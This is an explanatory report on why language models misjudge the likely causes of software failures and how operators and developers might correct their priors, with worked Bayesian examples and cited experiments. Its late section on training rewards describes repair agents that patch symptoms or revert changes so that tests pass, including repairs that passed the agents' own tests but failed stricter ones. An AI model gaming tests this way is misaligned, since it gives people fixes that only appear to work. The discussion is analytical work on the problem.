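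The prediction is rough because Lou and colleagues studied tools for building Java programs, and the effect could be small because the agent can read the faulty instruction. A ratio of 1.9 would also be ambiguous if missing dependencies really are about twice as common as version errors. We would still need to know the actual share of failures due to each cause in the same kinds of project to tell whether the agent had learned a bias or a fact.

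## Correcting the skew

Correcting a skewed model doesn't require knowing where the skew came from. If a model overestimates how often damaged cached files cause crashes, the same arithmetic corrects the estimate whether the model learned it from forums, manuals or post-training. The arithmetic requires only the prior the model used and a better one to replace it. Similar corrections have improved models' probabilities on other tasks. But no study found so far has measured whether any remedy, including prompts and changes to training, makes a model's assumptions about the causes of software failures more accurate.

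### Replacing the prior

Under Bayes' rule, a posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Dividing the posterior by the prior the model used leaves the likelihood, and multiplying by the reference share puts a better prior in its place:

corrected probability ∝ posterior × reference share ÷ prior the model used

The last step is to renormalise, which means dividing each result by the total so that they add up to 100%. In the invented example of the app that would not start, take a model that has the forum shares as its prior and has read the log line:

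| Cause | Model's posterior | Reference share ÷ prior | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: damaged cached files | 41.7% | 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| B: wrong configuration | 16.7% | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| C: defect in the new code | 25.0% | 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| D: incompatible dependency | 16.7% | 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25 | 20.8% | 16.7% |

The corrected probabilities are the same as if the model had started from the reference shares. Nobody needs to know how probable the log line was under each cause, because the model's posterior already contains that information. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) describes the formula as a simple implication of Bayes' rule, provided that the posteriors and the ratios are correct. ("Label shift" is the statistical term for a change in how common each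 category is.)

The formula can't correct errors in how a model weighs evidence. The log line is three times as probable under C as under the other causes. If the model treated it as only 1.7 times as probable, the correction would raise C to 36% instead of 50%. If the model ignored the line, the correction would give the reference shares, with B ranked first.

Overconfidence also distorts the result. Suppose post-training has doubled all the model's log odds, so that its posterior is 59.5% for A and 21.4% for C. Applying the same ratios then gives 23.0% for A instead of 13.3%. Halving the log odds first, a form of temperature scaling, restores the original posterior, and the correction then gives the right 13.3%. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) derives the general result that the best procedure is ordinary recalibration followed by a correction for the new frequencies.

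### Dividing by the wrong prior

The formula divides by the model's prior, which may differ from the forum shares. If the model was already accurate, with C at 50% and A at 13.3%, applying the ratios in the table raises C to 69% and lowers A to 2.9%. Someone might then skip a two-minute check that would have fixed the app more than one time in eight. If the model gives equal weight to the forum and reference shares, the correction also puts C too high, at 60.5%.

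The right divisor is the model share, m, measured with the same model, settings and question wording. If the share for A is 35% when the question reads like a bug report and 65% when it reads like a forum post, the correct ratios are 0.57 and 0.31, so one ratio can't correct both. Errors in the reference shares also carry over into the corrected probabilities.

The formula needs probabilities, so it can't be applied to a chatbot's answer that names only one cause. The operator would have to ask for percentages or sample many answers, and either method can misstate the model's probabilities.

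### Estimating the new prior from undiagnosed failures

A company may have thousands of crash reports and few established causes. Expectation-maximisation can sometimes estimate the shares without any diagnoses. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) sets out the procedure, which Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002:

1. Take the prior the model used as the first estimate of the shares.
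2. Correct the posterior for every failure, using the current estimate as the new prior.
3. Average the corrected posteriors to get the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the app example, the log line appears in 30% of real failures, but a model with the forum prior would predict it in 24%. The procedure accounts for the difference by raising its estimate of how common C is from 10% to 11.2%, then to 12.4%, and eventually to the correct 25%.

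The correction does much less for damaged cached files (A). The log line is equally probable under A, B and D, so it can't show their relative frequency. Those three causes stay in the same proportions to each other as in the forum, which leaves A at 41.7%, compared with a reference share of 20%. To correct this, crash reports would need to contain evidence that distinguishes damaged cached files from the other causes.

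Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) point out in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that the procedure also needs accurate probabilities for every category to find the true shares reliably, which is a stricter condition than accurate confidence in the top answer. Their alternative starts with the cases where the model's confidence is highest and updates the shares one case at a time. It estimated the shares more accurately on two collections of small images, but nobody appears to have tried it on failures.

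The most relevant experiments are in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026), which tests models that return probabilities for a list of options instead of text, including a commercial one called Jev. The models classify financial news, hate speech, questions and two sets of requests to digital assistants. The paper resamples the test cases to change how common each category is, then compares ways of correcting the probabilities.

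Expectation-maximisation lowered Jev's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated. It had no clear effect on the other three. Even where it helped, the improvement was small. On hate speech, the error fell from 27.1 to 25.4 points, while a method that also used labelled examples reduced it to 7.1.

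Jev's training frequencies for these tasks are unknown, so Iqbal and colleagues estimated its prior from its average prediction on a separate set of examples. Dividing by the true frequencies of the categories instead increased the error, because Jev's probabilities did not reflect those frequencies. On financial news, the error was 10.7 points without correction, 8.9 with the average prediction and 17.2 with the true frequencies.

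This method would probably not remove a skew towards generic fixes. In the app example, a model with the forum prior assigns an average of 49.3% to A and 11.2% to C across real failures. If an operator takes that average as the prior the model used, the first round of expectation-maximisation multiplies every posterior by 1 and the procedure stops. Similarly, when Iqbal and colleagues resampled the test cases without changing the frequencies, the correction changed Jev's error by only 0.1 and 0.4 points on the two datasets. The method can track a change in the mix of failures from one month to the next, but removing a skew that was always there requires either a separate measurement of the model share or some confirmed diagnoses.

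Another limit is that multiplication cannot raise a cause's probability if it starts at zero. Jev gave the right answer a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of cases, depending on the dataset.

### Content-free and batch calibration

Content-free calibration estimates a model's bias toward each option from an input with no content, such as "N/A", and divides it out. This makes all the options equally likely before any evidence is given, so a cause behind 1% of crashes would start with the same probability as one behind 40%. The input also describes no symptom, so it is more likely to reveal a bias toward the first option or a common word than an assumption about crashes.

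The method did badly on the two datasets where expectation-maximisation helped. Iqbal and colleagues found that it lowered macro-F1 there by 7.6 to 27.0 points for every model they had not trained on the task. Macro-F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 100, counting rare categories as much as common ones. Jev's calibration error on financial news rose from 10.7 to 47.2 points. On the other datasets, macro-F1 changed by at most 2.7 points, except in one case, where it changed by 9.8.

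Batch calibration divides by the model's average output over real inputs, which reflects both any bias in the model and how often each cause actually occurs. Suppose a bad update makes C the cause of 80% of a week's failures, and an accurate model gives C a probability of 92% after reading the log line. If that week's failures form the batch, full batch calibration would lower C to 50%, because it would treat C's high frequency that week as bias.

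The *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker version that removes only part of the average, and warns that it lowers accuracy when the mix of categories is extreme. In tests on two tasks with 20 options, this version raised average accuracy by 1.5 and 0.7 percentage points, while showing the options in every rotation and averaging the results had raised it by 7.2 and 5.9 points. Before the rotations were averaged, reversing the list had changed a third of the answers. An operator who corrects for base rates without rotating the list may therefore be correcting the smaller problem.

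### Reducing the influence of a prior inside a model

Developers with access to a model's internals can try to weaken a prior where it arises. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They had it count repeated letters, decode a simple cipher and form acronyms, which are tasks where common answers interfere with correct ones. In one case the model decoded every letter of "infidel" correctly and then wrote "infield".

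The researchers first asked the model to guess answers before it had seen the encoded text, to measure its prior. Then they translated the internal state at each of the model's 32 layers into a ranking of possible answers and compared each ranking with the prior. Most layers matched the prior either on nearly every question or on almost none, which suggested that changing a single layer might be enough.

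| Version of the model | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Told not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| One layer fine-tuned | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

None of the test answers appeared in the training examples, so the model had not simply memorised them. After fine-tuning, its counting errors no longer favoured round numbers. More direct edits failed. Steering the model towards its input and away from its prior gave 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms, and removing a direction linked to word frequency gave 19.8% and 6.7%.

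These results don't carry over easily to diagnosis. The letters in a cipher fully determine the answer, so the prior should have no influence. A one-sentence crash report leaves many causes possible, and a model without a prior would treat them all as equally likely. Telling a chatbot to ignore what it knows could therefore discard accurate base rates along with inaccurate ones. The experiments also tested only priors over words and numbers, and a prior over causes may not be confined to a few layers.

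### Base rates in the prompt

The simplest way to supply a better prior is to write it in the prompt. A support chatbot's instructions could list the causes of the last 100 crashes with a given symptom, such as 20 from damaged cached files and 30 from configuration. The models that Filbry and colleagues tested could combine a stated prior with evidence almost exactly when they reasoned before answering, so current models should be able to use such figures.

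Local counts are often small. One remedy is to treat the wider reference shares as a number of imaginary earlier failures. If an office has recorded ten crashes, six of them due to C, and the reference share of 25% counts as 20 imaginary crashes, the estimate for C is

(6 + 5) ÷ (10 + 20) = 37%

The choice of 20 sets how quickly local experience overrides the wider figures.

The closest experiment put a different kind of frequency in the prompt, namely how often each measurement looks abnormal when nothing is wrong. In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a banking system in which experimenters had introduced faults. Existing tools passed a model any measurement that looked abnormal but left out this frequency. One memory reading rose and fell every five minutes as the software cleared unused data, and a tool flagged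 it in 97% of fault-free periods. The component at fault was on the list of suspects in 99% of incidents but had the largest anomaly score in only 8%.

Lee and colleagues examined Qwen3-4B, which justified its diagnosis by large anomaly scores in 76% of 640 attempts. In 68% it departed from its own analysis of how the fault had spread. They added each signal's normal frequency to the prompt and trained the model to prefer its more accurate conclusions. It then diagnosed 48.7% of the incidents correctly, compared with 18.5% for an earlier system built on a model more than three times the size.

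That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the frequencies from the effect of the training. The frequencies also improve the likelihoods but not the prior. A memory warning that appears almost all the time is weak evidence of a memory fault, but its frequency doesn't show how often memory faults occur. A good prompt would include both how often the warning appears and how often the fault occurs.

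An operator can test whether a model uses the base rates it receives by adapting the questions that Vitali and Banaji used. One version of the prompt would state the reference shares and the other the forum shares. With the same log line, the odds of A against C should be 6.25 times as high in the second version. A smaller change would mean the model still relies partly on its own prior or treats the figures as unreliable.

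If a model uses the stated base rates, its answers need no further correction. Applying the formula as well would correct them twice, and C would go to 69% again.

### Retrieving past incidents

Past incidents can show a model the causes that occur in a particular system. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, tested this on 653 incidents from a year of Microsoft's email service. Their system, RCACopilot, collects diagnostic data on a new incident and finds five similar past incidents, favouring recent ones. GPT-4 then chooses the incident with the same cause or classifies the cause as new.

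RCACopilot scored 0.766 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, while GPT-4 without the past incidents scored 0.026. Much of that gap may come from vocabulary, because engineers had given the causes names that a model was unlikely to guess, such as "HubPortExhaustion" and "DispatcherTaskCancelled". The first time RCACopilot processed an incident caused by a full disk, it labeled the cause "I/O Bottleneck", which was close but did not match the engineers' label.

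The preference for recent incidents makes sense because 93.8% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days. But 25% of all incidents were the first with their cause, so they had no precedent. The system was also weaker on rare causes, scoring 0.533 when every cause counted equally.

RCACopilot deliberately picks the five past incidents it shows the model from different categories and doesn't include how often each cause occurred, so a cause that occurred 27 times during the year looks no more common than one that occurred twice. Adding the counts would be easy. Showing a single past case can be worse than showing none. Lee and colleagues found that the effect of one solved example depended largely on whether it named the same faulty component as the new incident, which suggests that the model was copying the answer.

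Records of similar failures may still help a model make more specific diagnoses. In *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026), a model without access to past accident records attributed a ship explosion to alcohol vapour because the crew had been drinking. When given records of similar accidents, it correctly identified propane. This is a single case from another field, chosen as an illustration.

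The source of retrieved text also matters. A chatbot that searches the web for an error message will often find forum threads. It could then base its estimate of how common each cause is on those threads, even if training had given it an accurate estimate.

### Requiring evidence before action

An operator could also leave the model's prior alone and forbid the model to act without evidence. *Spike-Killer* (Zeng and Yang, 2026) describes such a procedure for one Windows laptop that stuttered during a game. Before each change, the model had to collect evidence, propose a mechanism and classify the risk. The procedure also required a saved copy of the original state, a human's approval and a check of the result.

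The model's command to remove one leftover startup entry deleted the whole list of programs that launch when Windows starts. The check afterwards caught the mistake, and the researchers rebuilt the entries.

The procedure was less successful at finding the cause. The user reported that the stutter had gone, but by then the researchers had made several changes at once and restarted the computer. The number of running processes fell from 318 to 221, but the first count came after 46 hours of use and the second about eight minutes after the restart. Zeng and Yang therefore do not claim that any particular change improved performance.

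Asking for alternatives is a rule that takes less effort. Riddell and colleagues counted a model as anchored if it settled on a definite cause after listing fewer than two reasonable alternatives, and a prompt could require at least two. But a model can list three causes and still give the first one far too much probability. More evidence reduces the harm from a bad prior but doesn't change the prior, so the skew would return with the next one-sentence crash report.

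### Changing the training text

Developers can also try to change the prior itself, for example by weighting each forum answer by the reference share of its cause divided by the forum share. In the app example, an answer that implies A would count 0.4 times and one that implies C would count 2.5 times. The weighted shares are then 20%, 30%, 25% and 25%, and the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's predicted shares match them.

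With these weights, 100 forum answers give only as much statistical information as about 68 unweighted ones, and a mistake in one of the ten answers about C counts two and a half times. Someone would also have to label the cause that each answer implies, symptom by symptom. Reweighting can't help with causes that nobody writes about, because there are no answers to reweight.

Adding confirmed diagnoses avoids that last problem but could require many of them. If 50% of forum answers blame damaged cached files, lowering that share to 20% without deleting anything would take 150 added diagnoses of other causes for every 100 answers.

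Far fewer examples may be enough in later fine-tuning. Iqbal and colleagues found that a small open model outperformed Jev after training on 100 labelled examples for two of the tasks and at most 2,500 for the rest, although only marginally on the hardest one. The tasks were to classify short texts, so the number needed for software faults could be quite different.

The added diagnoses should include each cause about as often as it occurs in practice. Fine-tuning on a collection such as Defects4J, where every fix changed source code, might teach a model that damaged cached files never cause failures. The training text should also keep the advice to try a quick fix first where that is sensible. An answer could recommend clearing the cache and add that the configuration is the more likely cause.

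None of this shows that the change would generalise beyond the symptoms in the training text. The controlled training experiment described earlier would help settle that.

### Rewarding correct answers and passing tests

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct diagnoses could improve a model's base rates, depending on the form of the reward. Suppose a model sees only the symptom and receives one point for naming the right cause. With the reference shares, it does best by always answering B, which is right 30% of the time. Naming each cause as often as it occurs would be right only 25.5% of the time, so this reward encourages the model to give a single answer. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true cause, the model does best on average by stating accurate probabilities.

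Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, come closest to testing how rewards affect the use of priors. They trained four small models to find the best explanation for a set of observations. They rewarded one version only for correct answers, and the other also for accounting for more of the evidence and for reasoning from it to the explanation.

For one of the models, another model scored how much the reasoning took into account what is typical or probable in advance. The score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 with the reward for correct answers alone and rose to 0.72 with the fuller reward. The reasoning also covered fewer alternative explanations with the first reward and more with the fuller one. On a test of debugging programs that use several software libraries, the fuller reward raised the four models' success rates by 1 to 3.75 percentage points.

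A higher score doesn't mean a model's base rates are more accurate. A model could say in every answer that cache problems are common and be wrong each time. Salimi and colleagues measured how the models reasoned, not the probabilities they assigned to causes before seeing evidence. No study found so far measures those probabilities before and after any training and compares them with real failure data.

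Training on software tasks usually rewards a model for passing tests, so any fix that works earns the reward, whatever caused the fault. If clearing the cache also fixed 30% of dependency faults, as in the earlier example, over a quarter of the rewards for clearing it would come from those faults. If the training also favours short attempts, a model could learn to clear the cache first while learning little about why that works.

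Repair agents sometimes make generic fixes, such as undoing the latest change. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that engineers complained that an agent had undone the change blamed for a failing test, or edited the program, when the right solution was to correct the test. The developers responded by adding a check that rejects repairs too similar to a simple reversal. A training reward could include the same check.

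Tests that an agent writes for itself are even weaker evidence. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 programming tasks that needed only a small change but that no agent had solved. The best agents found the right file in all 12, but in ten they repaired the symptom instead of the cause or misjudged how much to change. One bug doubled an image's resolution every time a program reloaded it. The agent changed four files that display images, but the real fix was three lines in the code that saves them. The agents' repairs passed the tests the agents had written but failed the benchmark's, which checked behaviour closer to the cause.

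Better tests can make the reward depend more on whether a repair fixes the cause. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write tests that reject wrong repairs, including deliberately broken versions of its own repairs. After training, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. The share of repairs accepted by its tests that were correct rose from 26.8% to 41.7%, so most accepted repairs were still wrong.

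When the tests are thorough, finding the cause and passing them seem to go together. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents look for bugs by using an application, they identified the root cause in 43.8% of attempts and passed the main test in 41.0%. Most failures came before the fix. One agent reproduced a bug in merging two authors' records but blamed the program's handling of capital letters, when the program was inserting a duplicate. Rewarding success on tests like these might well improve diagnosis. But the bugs are all in source code, so models wouldn't learn from them how often a stale cache or a transient fault causes a failure.

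Fault injection would let experimenters reward a model for identifying the correct cause, but they would need to inject faults in realistic proportions. Injecting every type of fault equally often would reward the model for treating all causes as equally common. Scoring an explanation by its resemblance to an engineer's report would be a poor substitute, because Tran and colleagues found that such scores also reward stock phrases about how an incident ended.

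### Choosing by access

Someone using a chatbot can't change its training and usually can't see its probabilities. Their best remedy is to give it more evidence: the exact error message, what changed before the failure and which fixes have already failed. Asking for several possible causes with percentages, and for an observation that would distinguish the top two, also helps. Anyone about to follow advice to restart or reinstall should first save the log and any data that the fix could erase.

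An operator, such as a company that runs a support chatbot on another firm's model, can keep records of confirmed causes of failure. The easiest remedy to try is adding recent counts of these causes to the prompt, and the operator can easily remove them if they don't help. With a few hundred confirmed diagnoses, the operator could also recalibrate the model's probabilities. *AnyJev* did this with 100 to 500 labelled examples per question and cut the average calibration error on one task from 22.3 to 8.8 points.

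The operator's reference shares should reflect the causes of failure among people who ask for help. Suppose all of them have already cleared the cache without success, and that clearing it fixes 95% of cache faults, 30% of dependency faults and nothing else. The share for cache faults would then fall from 20% to about 1%, and the share for dependency faults from 25% to about 24%, while the other two shares would rise from 30% and 25% to about 41% and 34%. Using the original figures would bring back much of the skew towards the cache.

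Only the model's developer can change the prior for everyone, so the developer's mistakes can do more harm. Base rates that suit office laptops, for example, may be wrong for phones or cloud servers. A cautious developer would measure the model shares for many symptoms before and after each stage of training, including some symptoms left out of the new data. If the shares for the omitted symptoms also moved towards the reference shares, that would be the first direct evidence that training can correct a model's general assumptions about why things break.
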